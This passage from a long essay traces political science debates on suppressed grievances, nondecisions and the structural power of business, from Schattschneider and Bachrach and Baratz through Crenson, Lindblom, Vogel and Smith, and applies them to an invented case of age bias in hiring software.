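| A chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves | One family | Often, if the conversations survive |

The same change can belong in different rows at different times. A firm that dismisses 400 people on one day gives them a common grievance, and they probably know how to contact one another. If it instead cuts 400 jobs over five years by not replacing people who leave, those who would have been hired will never know they missed out. A firm that wants to avoid trouble may prefer the slower method for this reason.

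The risk of a sudden catastrophe is also diffuse until the catastrophe happens. Suppose someone values their own life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use to evaluate safety rules. Lowering their chance of death by one in ten million is then worth a dollar to them, so they would not give $50 for it out of self-interest. Campaigns against such dangers therefore have to rely on donors and on people who care about others.

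Victims of concentrated harm can sometimes get a fault corrected for everyone. A family that sues over a chatbot's advice may force the developer to change the product for all its users, and other people may learn from court documents what went wrong. But powerful victims can also settle only for themselves, as in Stigler's soap example. A publisher that objects to a developer's use of its archive may accept a licence fee and drop the matter, and the freelance writers whose work was in the archive may get nothing.

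## 1960–1980: Complaints that never reach a decision

People who know what has harmed them and have organised still need an official body to take up their complaint. Pluralists studied power by looking at who got their way in city and legislative decisions. In the early 1960s a few American political scientists objected that this method left out complaints that never reached a decision. A researcher who looked only at decisions could mistake a suppressed complaint for contentment.

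### Which conflicts get in

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, a presidential address to the American Political Science Association, said that any modern society has billions of potential conflicts. Only a few can become significant, so political institutions have to stop most from growing. Schattschneider argued that institutions never do this neutrally. The rules of a legislature or a party make some conflicts easy to pursue and others nearly impossible, which he called the mobilization of bias. The phrase became famous through his book *The Semisovereign People* (1960).

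One way to contain a conflict is to leave it without a public agency that has the power to act on it. Schattschneider's example was the frustration of people in large metropolitan areas, which rarely led to government action because the necessary institutions did not exist. Conflicts also displace one another, so a bigger dispute about something else may threaten a campaign more than its opponents do. The campaign against age bias in hiring software could face both problems if the labour regulator has power over employers but not software companies, and the legislature spends the whole year arguing about immigration.

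The 1960 book added that the losing side in a private dispute has a reason to draw in bystanders, while the winning side prefers to keep it private. In the hiring case, the software company might pay any applicant who threatens to sue in exchange for silence.

Some bias is unavoidable because no legislature has time for everything. A complaint can therefore go unheard without anyone suppressing it, and most of the later argument was about how to tell whether someone had.

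### The issues Dahl did not study

Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), the best-known pluralist study of a city, examined decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and found that largely different people were influential in each. Pluralists took such results as evidence that no single advantage, such as money, brought excessive power. *Neo-Pluralism* reports that they called this kind of inequality "noncumulative". Dahl thought a fair test of who rules needs issues on which groups actually disagree.

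Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two professors at Bryn Mawr College, replied in 1962 that power has a second face. Someone who wins an open fight over a decision has power, but so does someone who can keep the discussion to subjects that don't threaten them. If a city's richest residents had kept taxation off the agenda for twenty years, someone who studied only its most contested decisions would never find out.

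Bachrach and Baratz (1963) developed the idea in a second article, *Decisions and Nondecisions*. They described a situation in which dominant values, accepted rules, power relations and force, alone or together, prevent a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. This can happen without anyone deciding anything. By 1970, as Lukes (1974) reports in *Power*, they were defining a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the interests of whoever makes it. The later definition gives researchers a decision to look for, but it covers fewer cases.

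Their example in 1963 came from a study of a small town that the researchers called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but did not voice them, knowing that the town settled everything by unanimous vote, that rural values prevailed, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves.

### How a complaint gets stopped

The crudest method is force. In the American South of the 1960s, police and mobs jailed, beat and sometimes killed people who campaigned for civil rights.

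Threats take less effort, but whether they work depends on the person threatened. Bachrach and Baratz argued that a threat works only if the target understands what is wanted, minds the penalty, would lose more by defying the threat than by giving in, and believes that the other side will carry it out. Black students who sat down at segregated lunch counters knew that they might get hurt, but the cause mattered more to them. A recruiter who distrusts the hiring program may well have less conviction than those students and have a mortgage to pay.

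A third method is to appeal to procedure. Officials can refer a complaint to a committee, ask for another study or point out that it came in on the wrong form. Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, gives several examples from Gary, Indiana, where US Steel's plant, the largest steelworks in the country, was emptying more than 600 million gallons of used water a day into a river and Lake Michigan. When the city's health commissioner asked the state to test samples from the river, the state's pollution board replied that it tested only drinking water for local health departments. One of the officials involved soon went to work for another steel company. In 1970 the board ordered US Steel to treat its waste properly, but a court sent the case back because the board had made many errors, including failing to keep a transcript of the first hearing. This gave the company more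 time, though Greer did not think the court was biased towards industry, since it upheld a much stronger order on air pollution at about the same time.

If a complaint gets through the existing procedure, its opponents can change the rules. In 1957 Black residents of Tuskegee, Alabama, were close to outvoting white residents in city elections. The state legislature redrew the city's boundary as a figure with twenty-eight sides, which left almost every Black voter outside. (The US Supreme Court ruled against the new boundary in 1960.)

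The last method requires no action from the powerful. People who expect to lose, or to suffer for trying, say nothing, as the school administrators in Springdale did. The political scientist Carl Friedrich had called this the rule of anticipated reactions. These expectations can be wrong. Bachrach and Baratz mention people who give in to what they think someone wants, then learn that they misread that person or that they would not have been punished for refusing. A legislator who drops a bill because he expects local employers to hate it may never learn that most of them didn't care.

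### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson studied this kind of silence in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), where he asked why some American cities had ignored dirty air for so long. He began with two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that had similar populations and similarly bad air. East Chicago passed an ordinance against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

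Crenson's main explanation was that Gary depended on one company. US Steel had founded the town in 1906 and still dominated its economy, whereas East Chicago had several large employers. Yet he found little sign that US Steel had fought clean air. Its executives agreed with campaigners that pollution was terrible and then did nothing either way, and one campaigner said that an open fight would have been more useful. People in Gary guessed what the company would accept and acted accordingly. Crenson concluded that US Steel's reputation for power had been enough to hold the issue back, and that it also influenced the ordinance the city finally wrote.

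He also pointed to Gary's strong party organisation, which relied on giving jobs and favours to individual supporters. Clean air made a poor reward because the party could not give it to some residents and withhold it from others. This is Olson's problem of collective goods from the politician's side.

Two towns can differ in many ways, so Crenson then used interviews with leaders in fifty-one American cities. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where the leaders thought industry was powerful, even after accounting for how dirty the air was. It also got less attention in cities where people talked a lot about economic development, much as Schattschneider would have expected.

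Greer's study of Gary's water offers a partial check on Crenson's account. Water pollution had never been an issue in local politics until Richard Hatcher campaigned for mayor in 1967, and after winning he did little about it. Greer found an unspoken fear in City Hall that pressure might drive US Steel out of town. The fear had some basis, because the cost of pollution equipment often influenced which old mills companies closed. But Greer also found more ordinary reasons, which a researcher looking for the company's influence might have missed. The mayor lacked a majority on the council throughout his first term, his officials knew little about the river, and residents were more worried about the air. The currents also carried most of the pollution away from Gary's water intake and towards Chicago's, which it reached in three or four days.

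By then the city was seriously trying to control air pollution from the same steelworks, though US Steel was still by far the most important company in town. The company's reputation had only delayed the issue, though for years.

### Can anyone observe a non-event?

Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, thought that this approach invited researchers to find whatever they were looking for, because for every event that occurs, an unlimited number of others do not. He accepted that a researcher could study outcomes that many residents had wanted but not got, but not ones that an outsider had decided they ought to want. In a passage that Lukes quotes, he warned that an analyst who claims to know a class's "real" interests can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with the analyst, and no evidence could then count against the theory.

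Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, added that the concept relies on unrealistic assumptions about politics and that much of the data it requires is hard or impossible to get. He also complained that nobody, including the people who introduced the term, had done research explicitly on nondecisions. Crenson's book came out the same year.

Bachrach and Baratz had answered the first part of this in 1963. They conceded that nobody can see a nondecision, but argued that a researcher can see a grievance that people hold and the rules and pressures that block it. They also accepted that if nobody in a town has a complaint, even a private one, a researcher cannot tell whether the agreement is genuine.

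A later objection accepts that a group has a grievance but doubts that anyone is to blame for its silence. Keith Dowding argued that groups often fail because they can't organise, even when nobody is trying to stop them. He used the term "blame fallacy" for the assumption that a powerful opponent must be holding them back. The opponent may simply be lucky. Dowding took this sense of luck from the philosopher Brian Barry, who defined it as the probability of getting what you want without trying. Trying may raise that probability, and Barry called the increase decisiveness. Lukes and Haglund (2005) criticise Dowding's work at length in *Power and Luck*.

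Suppose, using invented figures, that a town like Gary has a 70 per cent chance of passing no ordinance in a given decade if its steel company does nothing, and a 90 per cent chance if the company campaigns. The company's luck is then 0.7 and its decisiveness 0.2. But part of the 0.7 may be due to officials' fear of losing the company. If a similar town without a dominant employer has only a 40 per cent chance of inaction, the company's position accounts for the other 30 points, even though it has done nothing. Lukes and Haglund would call those 30 points power. They argue that a pattern of outcomes that keeps favouring the same people can't plausibly be luck alone, and that collective action problems are themselves partly the work of the powerful. American employers, for example, face only mild penalties when they break the law to keep out a union.

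Crenson's comparison is a fairly good answer to Polsby. People in East Chicago, also a steel town, wanted an ordinance and got one, so the missing ordinance in Gary is not an arbitrary choice from an endless list. The interviews in Gary also provide evidence, beyond the researcher's suspicion, to link the delay to US Steel.

The comparison is weaker evidence of how much of the delay the company caused, because two towns are too few to separate the effect of a single employer from that of a strong party organisation. The survey helps, but it measured what leaders believed about industry's power, and they might have inferred that power from the lack of action on pollution. Some residents of Gary may also have chosen their jobs over cleaner air. They had more at stake than people in East Chicago, where one company's departure would have left several others. Such a choice can be sensible and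 still depend on the company's position.

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) examines a coal valley in the Appalachian mountains where a British-owned company held most of the land. Many people there were poor and had obvious reasons to protest, but for long periods they did not. Gaventa traced about a century of the valley's history and found that people had rebelled and lost, and had learned from their defeats not to try again. They began to complain again when the company's hold weakened. This is strong evidence that their silence had not been consent, because it compares the same community under stronger and weaker company control.

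Gaventa was testing Lukes's argument that power has a third form, in which the powerful shape what people want so that no grievance arises. People who think a bad situation is natural, or can't imagine another, won't complain about it. Whether companies can do this to a whole electorate is a separate question, and much harder to test than whether they can discourage complaints people already have.

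### A test for suppressed complaints

The dispute suggests that anyone who claims to have found a nondecision should be able to produce a documented grievance, a case where people did raise the issue, either in a comparable town or in the same place at another time, and a traceable reason for the silence. The grievance addresses Polsby's worry about outsiders deciding what people ought to want. The comparison shows that silence was not the only likely result. The traceable reason, which might be a memo, an interview or a record of past reprisals, addresses Dowding's objection.

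| Case | Grievance | Comparison | Reason for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution in Gary, 1949–1962 | Yes, from campaigners | East Chicago | Interviews point to US Steel's reputation, with party organisation as a rival cause |
| Water pollution in Gary after the 1967 election | Weak: Hatcher had campaigned on it, but few residents pressed for action | None | City Hall feared losing US Steel, but it also knew little about the river, and much of the harm fell elsewhere |
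| Schools in Springdale | Yes, held privately | None | The administrators expected to lose |
| The Appalachian valley | Yes, at intervals | The same valley in other periods | Past defeats and dependence on the company |

The test is strict and will miss real cases. It can't detect Lukes's third form of power, because it starts from a grievance, and it is poor at detecting any harm that is the same everywhere.

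In the hiring case, suppose that the union brings its figures to two state legislatures. One holds a hearing. In the other state, where the software company has just announced a large new office, the committee chair emails colleagues that this would be a bad time to upset the company. The chair's email would pass all three parts, even if the company had never contacted the chair. The bookkeeper's silence would not pass, because she has no complaint about a program she has never heard of. Many people affected by AI may lack information as she does, since the companies hold most of the evidence.

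## 1977–1992: Lindblom's concession that business is not one interest among many

A committee chair may drop a hearing to avoid upsetting an employer, even if the employer has never contacted the chair. Lindblom came to believe that officials in every market economy often behave this way, usually with good reason. He and Dahl first wrote this in 1976, in a long new preface to *Politics, Economics, and Welfare*. *Neo-Pluralism*, a critique of their later work by the political scientist John Manley, quotes their statement that the role of businessmen in politics is "qualitatively different from that of any interest group". This was a large concession, because both men had spent two decades describing American politics as a competition among such groups. Lindblom set out the full argument in *Politics and Markets* in 1977.

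### Why officials give way before anyone asks

The argument starts from the decisions companies make about where to build, what technology to use, how to organise the work and how much to pay their managers. These choices can matter as much to a town as anything its council does. Economists often replied that customers are in charge, because a company that displeases them will fail. Lindblom answered, as Blokland explains in *Politics is no Match for Business* (2022), that customers have only a veto. They can refuse a finished product, but they have no say in decisions such as where to build the next factory.

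Governments can't order companies to do most of what the public needs from them. A law can forbid a company to dump waste in a river, but in a market economy it can't make the company build a plant or hire five hundred people, so a government that wants these things has to offer incentives. It pays for roads, research and training, and it offers tax breaks, tariffs and subsidies. Lindblom thought economists underestimated how much of this support a modern economy needs. In a passage quoted in a 1978 New York Review of Books review of his book, he ridiculed the idea that sales to customers alone could be enough of an incentive.

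Voters blame the government for unemployment and falling incomes. Officials can therefore lose their jobs because of investors' decisions, so they consider how business will react before they act on taxes or pollution. Lindblom wrote that an official who understands this does not have to be "bribed, duped, or pressured" to take business into account, and does not have to admire businessmen either.

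Lindblom called the result the privileged position of business. Political scientists now usually call this kind of influence structural power, because it comes from other people's dependence on a company. They contrast it with instrumental power, which a company wins by lobbying, donating and advertising. Lindblom thought that business had the advantage there too. Unlike Olson's large groups, a company already has money and staff, and its executives already know the officials from their talks about investment. (He also suspected that companies shape the opinions of the voters who are supposed to control them, a problem he called circularity.)

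On Lindblom's account, business doesn't always win. He expected companies and governments to quarrel constantly over terms, though neither would seriously challenge private property or the other's right to lead. In 1977 he even had the impression that government had been very slowly gaining authority over business for several decades. Blokland notes that this trend reversed almost as soon as the book was out.

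Blokland's modern example, Tesla's car factory in the thinly populated German state of Brandenburg, shows how much a government will do for an investor and the limits of its help. The state's Social Democratic leaders were among the factory's keenest supporters. New access roads were built, and a railway station was moved two kilometres at a cost of 50 million euros. Yet at the start of 2022 Tesla still had only provisional permits, because environmental checks and residents' objections had to be processed, and the factory opened about eight months late.

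### Punishment that nobody plans

In a short 1982 article, "The Market as Prison", Lindblom argued that the worst penalties for policies that business dislikes involve no threat. Suppose a factory manager cancels a planned extension because a new regulation means it would no longer be profitable. The manager doesn't mean to punish anyone, but some builders and machinists lose the chance of a job. If thousands of managers do the same, unemployment rises and the government gets the blame. Lindblom compared the market to a prison because a government can't go far in certain directions without setting off this automatic recoil.

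Plenty of voters might like a promise to double the minimum wage overnight, for example. But Farrelly (2007) points out in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* that no party would make that promise, because it would expect mass unemployment and a flight of investment.

Recoil also works without business organising as a whole, which Olson thought it had trouble doing. Each company acts in its own interest, and the effect on officials may be much the same as that of a well-funded campaign.

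Recoil may not always be a form of power. If doubling the minimum wage would put people out of work, an official who hesitates is protecting them, and would have to consider the same loss if the state owned the companies. Farrelly thinks a government should go ahead with a reform when the likely benefits outweigh the likely punishment. Lindblom did not deny that the losses were real, but it troubled him that they depended on what private owners thought would be profitable, and that voters could not remove those owners. He concluded, in Farrelly's summary, that no democracy had ever arisen without a market system and that no country with a market system could become fully democratic.

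The size of the recoil depends on whether a rule makes an investment unprofitable or only less profitable. In the hiring case, an age-testing rule would cost each software company $30 million. A company that makes a $100 million profit from the program would keep selling it, because it would still make $70 million. A company that makes $25 million would lose $5 million under the rule, so it would drop the program. A legislator can't easily tell the two companies apart, and both have a reason to claim that the rule would ruin them.

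### Mobil's reply

In February 1978 the oil company Mobil bought space on the opinion page of the *New York Times* for an advertisement called "Business and Pluralism". By Blokland's account, Mobil did not address Lindblom's arguments and only expressed concern that a Yale professor held them. *Charles Edward Lindblom, In Memoriam* (Premfors, Zucker and Blokland, 2018) reports that Lindblom wrote a response, but the newspaper would print it only if he paid, which he could not afford to do. In an interview twenty years later, he also told Blokland that Exxon had long been discussing funding for environmental research with the Yale institute he directed, but broke off contact without explanation after the book came out.

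These stories illustrate instrumental power better than structural power. Mobil could pay to be heard and Lindblom couldn't, but nobody's job depended on the advertisement. The advertisement didn't prevent the book from being recognized either. The book won an award from the American Political Science Association.

Later that year Herbert Schmertz (1978), a vice president of Mobil, asked in a letter to the *New York Review* why people found it so hard to accept that corporate employees could care about the environment and social programmes as much as officials or academics do. Many employees surely did, but Lindblom's argument doesn't depend on their caring less, because a manager who cares about clean air still has to invest the company's money where it will earn a return.

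### Vetoes and secrets

In "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), a sequel to his most famous article, Lindblom argued that American government was slow because so many people could block it. A committee, either chamber of Congress, the President or a court can stop a measure, and the privileged position of business and the legal rights of corporations add more vetoes. As a result, he argued, even small changes were too hard to make and came too seldom. He was replying to the many critics who, by the late 1970s, believed the United States had done so little about energy shortages, pollution and inequality because it took only small steps.

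Vetoes are especially damaging to a method that needs many decisions. Suppose a regulator wants to lower a pollution limit by a tenth every year, and each reduction has a one in four chance of surviving the vetoes. In ten years it can expect two or three reductions, which would leave the limit at 73 to 81 per cent of its original level, compared with 35 per cent without vetoes. A single law to halve the limit has to survive only once, and with the same one in four chance each year, it would have a 94 per cent chance of passing within the decade. In this example the large step works better, unless small ones provoke much less opposition. Lindblom thought they did, because they seldom threaten anything that people will fight hard to keep.

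He also pointed out a less obvious veto. Property rights let companies keep much of the information about their products, costs and methods from regulators. In the hiring case, the software company could call its training records and scoring formula trade secrets. The regulator then could not show that an age-testing rule was needed, so the company would hardly have to fight one. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since few companies would spend years developing a program that rivals could copy the next day. But a regulator can examine the scores without publishing the formula.

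### Ordinary and grand issues

In the 1979 article, Lindblom also narrowed his claim for partisan mutual adjustment. He still found many groups competing and correcting one another on ordinary issues, such as a tax rate or the safety of a drug, but he found this adjustment weak or absent on what he called grand issues. His list of these in *Politics and Markets*, which Manley reproduces, includes private enterprise itself, the freedom of corporations to run their own affairs, the distribution of income and wealth, and the close consultation between business and government. Lindblom thought business normally kept such issues off the agenda.

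In the hiring case, a rule on age testing is an ordinary issue. A union and a charity would support it, software companies would oppose it, and employers might be split. Whether employers should be free to replace their recruiters with a program without asking the staff or the applicants is closer to a grand issue. Fewer people would raise it, and most of those who did would get little response.

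The division isn't as sharp as Lindblom suggested. Olson noted that American business had failed to stop progressive taxation, which affects who gets what. In Sweden, the main trade union federation proposed in 1976 that large companies issue shares every year to funds controlled by employees, which would gradually have taken over much of Swedish industry. After years of argument and a mass protest by business owners, the government set up a much weaker version in the 1980s, and a later government abolished it. Strong unions had put a very grand issue on the agenda, but they did not get the policy they had asked for.

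The Swedish case also makes Lindblom's claim easier to test. Americans may not have debated corporate ownership because most of them were content with it, as Polsby would have suspected. Sweden shows that workers in a rich market democracy can want a different form of ownership, though it doesn't show how many Americans did.

Lindblom kept a good deal of his earlier position. He accepted that mutual adjustment represents some interests far better than others, even on ordinary issues, but he denied that this was a reason to prefer central control, which may be no fairer. A minister with authority over the whole economy would still depend on investors, and the well-off would still have easier access to the minister. When authority is divided among agencies, a group that loses in one can at least try another. A central planner would also face the same limits of time and knowledge as the official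 in the 1959 article.

### Manley's objection from the left

Manley thought this was a halfway position. In the 1976 preface, Dahl and Lindblom called for major structural reforms and redistribution of wealth and income, but they expected existing institutions to bring these about through many small changes. They spoke of "smuggling" reform into society. Manley asked how such defective institutions could reform themselves. He also objected that they blamed the public for what they saw as an irrational commitment to private ownership. Manley replied that where there are addicts, there are pushers. He shared Marx's view that a capitalist state exists to protect owners' property, so he thought continuing inequality was to be expected.

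The charge of inconsistency is partly fair. Pluralism seems to need a rough balance among groups, as Manley wrote, and Lindblom never specified how unequal they could become before the theory failed. But Manley also conceded that owners are not all-powerful and that the state may restrain or even expropriate some of them if they do enough damage. He wrote little in his article about when that happens, which is what someone who wants a particular harm corrected most needs to know. He also did not answer the practical point in the preface that nobody knows how to design a political system that can regularly make large changes.

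### Could a government buy back control?

In the last chapter of *Politics and Markets*, Lindblom suggested a remedy. Companies that sell to ordinary customers might accept close government supervision in return for assured profits, as arms manufacturers do. McNaugher's *Business and Bureaucracy* (1980), written for RAND, compared this idea with experience in the defence industry.

McNaugher agreed that the supervision could be real. The armed services followed contractors' costs and decisions so closely that their staffs amounted to a second management, but many of these companies put up with it because nobody else would buy what they made. Companies with good civilian markets had a choice, and some small suppliers were leaving defence work, mainly because orders had fallen after the Vietnam War but partly because of the paperwork. A government that wanted as much control over a soap manufacturer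 would have to pay a great deal for it. Lindblom himself had described profit-making as a kind of game that managers want to keep playing, and McNaugher saw no reason for them to give it up for little in return.

McNaugher also doubted that voters would get what they had paid for. In the early 1970s David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, told the services to fix the cost of each new weapon in advance and to accept lower performance if necessary to meet it. Some projects stayed close to their targets at first, but as production approached, the services asked for more performance and costs rose. McNaugher expected that the agencies Lindblom's scheme required would be just as hard to steer, and warned that this bureaucracy would gain a veto of its own.

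The comparison with weapons has limits, as McNaugher acknowledged. Much of the apparent waste in defence came from the military's demands for technology that did not yet exist, and in Lindblom's scheme ordinary customers would still choose the products. McNaugher is more persuasive about the concessions that control requires. A company that can sell or invest elsewhere can hold out for better terms, which is the same dependence the remedy was supposed to end.

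### Is business alone in this?

Cedric Sandford objected in a 1979 review, which Blokland quotes, that unions in Britain seemed to control output and employment as much as business did. Alan Wolfe, writing about France and Italy as well, argued that organised workers limit what owners can do. Lindblom had anticipated this objection. He accepted that British unions were unusually strong, and noted that some people blamed them for the country's slow growth. If those people were right, he argued, a market economy may work well only when business has far more influence than anyone else, and even a modest challenge to that influence may do damage. Aaron Wildavsky compared the position to Catch-22, with democracy suffering if business gets its way and the economy suffering if it doesn't.

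Blokland thinks events proved Lindblom right, because Margaret Thatcher's governments broke the power of the unions, whose membership fell from 13 million in 1979 to about 7.3 million in 2000. But factories and mines were also closing in those years, which would have reduced union membership under any government. Sweden also fits Lindblom's argument poorly, because its unions were stronger than Britain's and it still kept unemployment very low throughout the 1970s.

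David Vogel (1987) made the most direct attack in *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power*. He argued that Lindblom exaggerated how much the economy's performance depends on investment decisions, underestimated politicians' means of influencing those decisions, and overlooked that other people need inducements too. Vogel accepted that corporations had considerable political power but thought the ordinary study of interest groups could account for it.

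The point about inducements is strong. A democracy can't order people to become nurses any more than it can order a company to build a plant, so automatic recoil can also come from nurses, whom nobody would call privileged. If a government freezes their pay, some will leave and fewer will train, without a strike or even a meeting. Hospital waiting lists will grow, and voters will blame the health minister.

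Investors may still react to a much wider range of policies than nurses do. Nurses react to policies on health and pay, while investors may react to almost anything, including tax, pollution, wages and war. A shortage of nurses harms one service, but a fall in investment can reduce the tax revenue that pays for all public services. Vogel's objection therefore makes the privileged position of business a matter of degree that may vary by place and period.

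Vogel's notes cite a report in *The Economist* that companies with twenty or fewer employees created two-thirds of new American jobs between 1968 and 1976. Such companies are far too small to frighten a government, which counts against any theory that a few giant corporations get their way by threatening to harm the economy. It counts less against recoil, because ten thousand restaurants that each hire one waiter fewer reduce employment at least as much as closing a car plant does.

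### Working out when investment stops

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) built a formal model of how much a government can take from owners before they stop investing. They concluded that in one sense governments don't depend on owners at all, because with the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between owners and workers is compatible with steady private investment.

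A small example shows how this can be. An owner has $100 of profit and can either spend it now or invest it and have $110 next year. The government taxes profit only when the owner takes it out to spend. If the rate is always 50 per cent, the owner can spend $50 now or $55 next year. Without the tax the choice would have been $100 or $110. The tax halves both amounts, so waiting still brings 10 per cent more, and an owner who would have invested without the tax will invest with it. (The kind of tax matters. If the government instead took half of the $10 return, the choice would be between $100 and $105, and waiting would bring only 5 per cent.)

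Now suppose that the rate is 20 per cent, and that everyone expects a new government to raise it to 50 per cent next year. The owner can spend $80 now, or invest and have only $55 to spend later. Investment stops before the new rate takes effect, even though the rate would not deter investment once it had settled. Przeworski and Wallerstein likewise found in their model that a policy that redistributes income without reducing investment once it is in place can still reduce investment while people are waiting for it.

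For an owner who will wait a year for any gain at all, investing pays only if

(1 − t₁)(1 + r) > 1 − t₀

where t₀ is this year's tax rate, t₁ is the rate expected next year, and r is the return. When the two rates are equal they cancel out, which is why a constant tax does no damage. With a return of 10 per cent and a tax of 20 per cent, the owner will go on investing as long as next year's rate stays below about 27 per cent.

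By the same arithmetic, a government would do better to raise the tax in small steps. If it raised the rate from 20 to 50 per cent over five years, cutting the share that owners keep by about 9 per cent each year, they would always have just enough reason to invest. If owners wanted at least 5 per cent a year for waiting, the government would need eleven years. It could also avoid the loss by raising the tax overnight, but legislatures usually debate taxes in public for months, and owners it had surprised once would expect another surprise.

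The example leaves out foreign countries, where the owner might find a lower tax, but it still changes what a nervous official should learn from Lindblom. An official who drops a rule because investors dislike it may be giving up one they would soon have got used to. A legislature that threatens for three years to pass an age-testing rule may also lose more investment than one that passes it in its first month.

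Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, tested Lindblom's argument by comparing investment and taxes in sixteen rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. If Lindblom was right, governments should cut company taxes when investment is low. They did, and they cut them more during economic crises, when they also cut personal income taxes. But the cuts were relatively small. Swank also found that politics mattered and that governments had choices. Some may have lowered company taxes as part of a broader plan to keep up investment while giving their own supporters what they wanted.

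Swank's study is probably the fairest test of the argument from the period, and it supports a weaker version than the one in *Politics and Markets*. It may also understate the effect. Officials who guess correctly what investors will tolerate never provoke a fall in investment, so their caution would not show up as a response to one. In addition, Swank measured taxes, which governments can adjust by a percentage point at a time, whereas a minister's decision against a new safety rule produces no comparable figure.

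## 1966–2014: When business loses and when it wins

In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), a history of about three decades of American politics, Vogel tried to explain why the political power of business rises and falls. He described a period in which companies lost most of the big fights over regulation, followed by a recovery that was well under way by 1978. Companies controlled investment the whole time, so something else must explain the change.

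### A decade of defeats

Nearly 50,000 Americans died on the roads in 1965, the year a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, published a book blaming the design of cars. The deaths were well known, but Congress had done little about car design. Then it emerged that General Motors had hired a detective to spy on Nader. The company's president apologised to him at a congressional hearing, and politicians sensed that consumer protection could be popular, as Waldman recounts in a review of *Fluctuating Fortunes*. Congress passed a car safety law within months.

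Nader's organisations and environmental groups such as the Sierra Club became known as the public-interest movement. They campaigned for benefits that nearly everyone shares, such as clean air, which Olson had thought hardly anyone would organise for. Feminist and civil rights groups often took their side, and unions sometimes did. In *The Power of Business in America*, an early version of his argument, Vogel (1983) noted that Congress passed as many consumer protection laws between 1965 and 1970 as in the previous seventy-five years. Business had initiated only a handful of them.

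| Year | Law | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highway Safety Act and a companion law on vehicles | Brought in federal safety standards for roads and cars |
| 1969 | National Environmental Policy Act | Made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their plans |
| 1970 | Clean Air Act | Set national limits on air pollution |
| 1970 | Occupational Safety and Health Act | Created federal safety inspections of workplaces |
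| 1972 | Clean Water Act | Required permits for discharging waste into rivers and lakes |
| 1972 | Consumer Product Safety Act | Created an agency that could ban dangerous products |
| 1976 | Toxic Substances Control Act | Let the government demand tests of chemicals |

Elinson reports in *Shifting Coalitions* (2015) that the federal staff enforcing the new rules grew from 9,707 in 1970 to 52,098 in 1975. Private citizens could also sue to make agencies and companies comply. National rules weakened the kind of fear that had kept Gary quiet, because a steel company could no longer escape regulation by moving to another state.

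Companies were badly prepared for this. Wilson (2001), in a review of *American Business and Political Power* and two other books, suggests that the calm of the 1950s had given them a false sense of security. They relied on old ties with a few powerful lawmakers, which helped little once all of Congress was competing for credit on a popular issue. By 1970, according to Waldman, Congress and President Nixon were each trying to look greener than the other, and the clean air bill got stricter week by week.

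Executives were also preoccupied with trade unions. Elinson found that business groups still treated them as a main threat well into the 1970s, when the unions were already losing influence. But he thinks business also lacked leverage over Nixon. The Democrats depended on the unions, so business had no other party to turn to, and Nixon could take its support for granted while courting voters who worried about pollution and safety at work.

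### The recovery, and Vogel's explanation

In 1971 a corporate lawyer, Lewis Powell, wrote a confidential memo to the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business association. He was responding to what Financial History (2017) describes as a rising demand for business to strike back. The heads of the biggest companies founded the Business Roundtable the next year. Companies hired more lobbyists, set up committees to collect money for candidates, and copied their opponents' use of lawsuits. More than a hundred organisations combined to defeat a bill that would have let building unions picket a whole site over a dispute with one contractor. In 1978 Congress rejected both a new consumer protection agency and a reform of labour law, and it cut the tax on capital gains. Carter and Reagan later relaxed some environmental and car safety rules to help struggling industries, but most of the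 big laws survived.

Vogel explained business's wins and losses mainly by what the public believed about the long-term strength of the economy. People who take growth for granted will ask companies to pay for cleaner air. People who fear for their living standards are more willing to leave companies alone, and officials then have more reason to fear the loss of investment that Lindblom called automatic recoil. A short slump should not change this belief, which fits Vogel's otherwise puzzling judgment that business influence was lowest during the recession of 1974–75, just after the oil embargo and Nixon's resignation.

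Elinson objects that economic crises can push policy either way. The Depression of the 1930s produced the New Deal, which most business leaders hated. Public opinion also moved less than Congress did. In Harris polls, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of business fell from 31 per cent in 1976 to 24 per cent in 1978, while the share who wanted less rose only from 27 to 30 per cent. Elinson gives more weight to the alliances that business groups built with other groups around the Republican Party. A less hostile public probably made the victories of 1978 possible, but companies still had to organise to win them.

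### Why a united business lobby often loses

A history with two turning points can be explained in many ways, so Mark Smith studied far more cases in *American Business and Political Power* (2000). He used the positions of the Chamber of Commerce, whose members come from almost every industry, to identify issues on which business was united. *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, in American Affairs, puts the number of these issues at well over two thousand. Smith found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it.

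The defeats happen because the issues that unite all companies, such as tax rates, air pollution and liability for faulty products, are big enough for voters, unions and citizens' groups to care about too, not because of unity itself. A tax break for one industry doesn't unite business, but it attracts little opposition. Smith also worried about the many technical issues on which business has no serious opponent, since their effects add up.

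Smith then tested the claim that governments give in to business because they need its investment. If they do, policy should favour business more when the economy is weak. He found no sign of this, which counts against Vogel as well as Lindblom. Wilson thought it risky to rest so much on finding no statistical relationship when public opinion and pro-business policy are so hard to measure. Swank's comparison of company taxes did find a small effect.

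In a study of nearly a hundred randomly chosen lobbying issues, described in American Affairs, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relationship between spending and who won. Rich groups often had poorer allies, and there were usually rich groups on both sides. Changing the law was also much harder than defending it, whatever a group spent. This helps a company whose product is already on sale, because it only has to keep the law as it is.

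### Quiet politics

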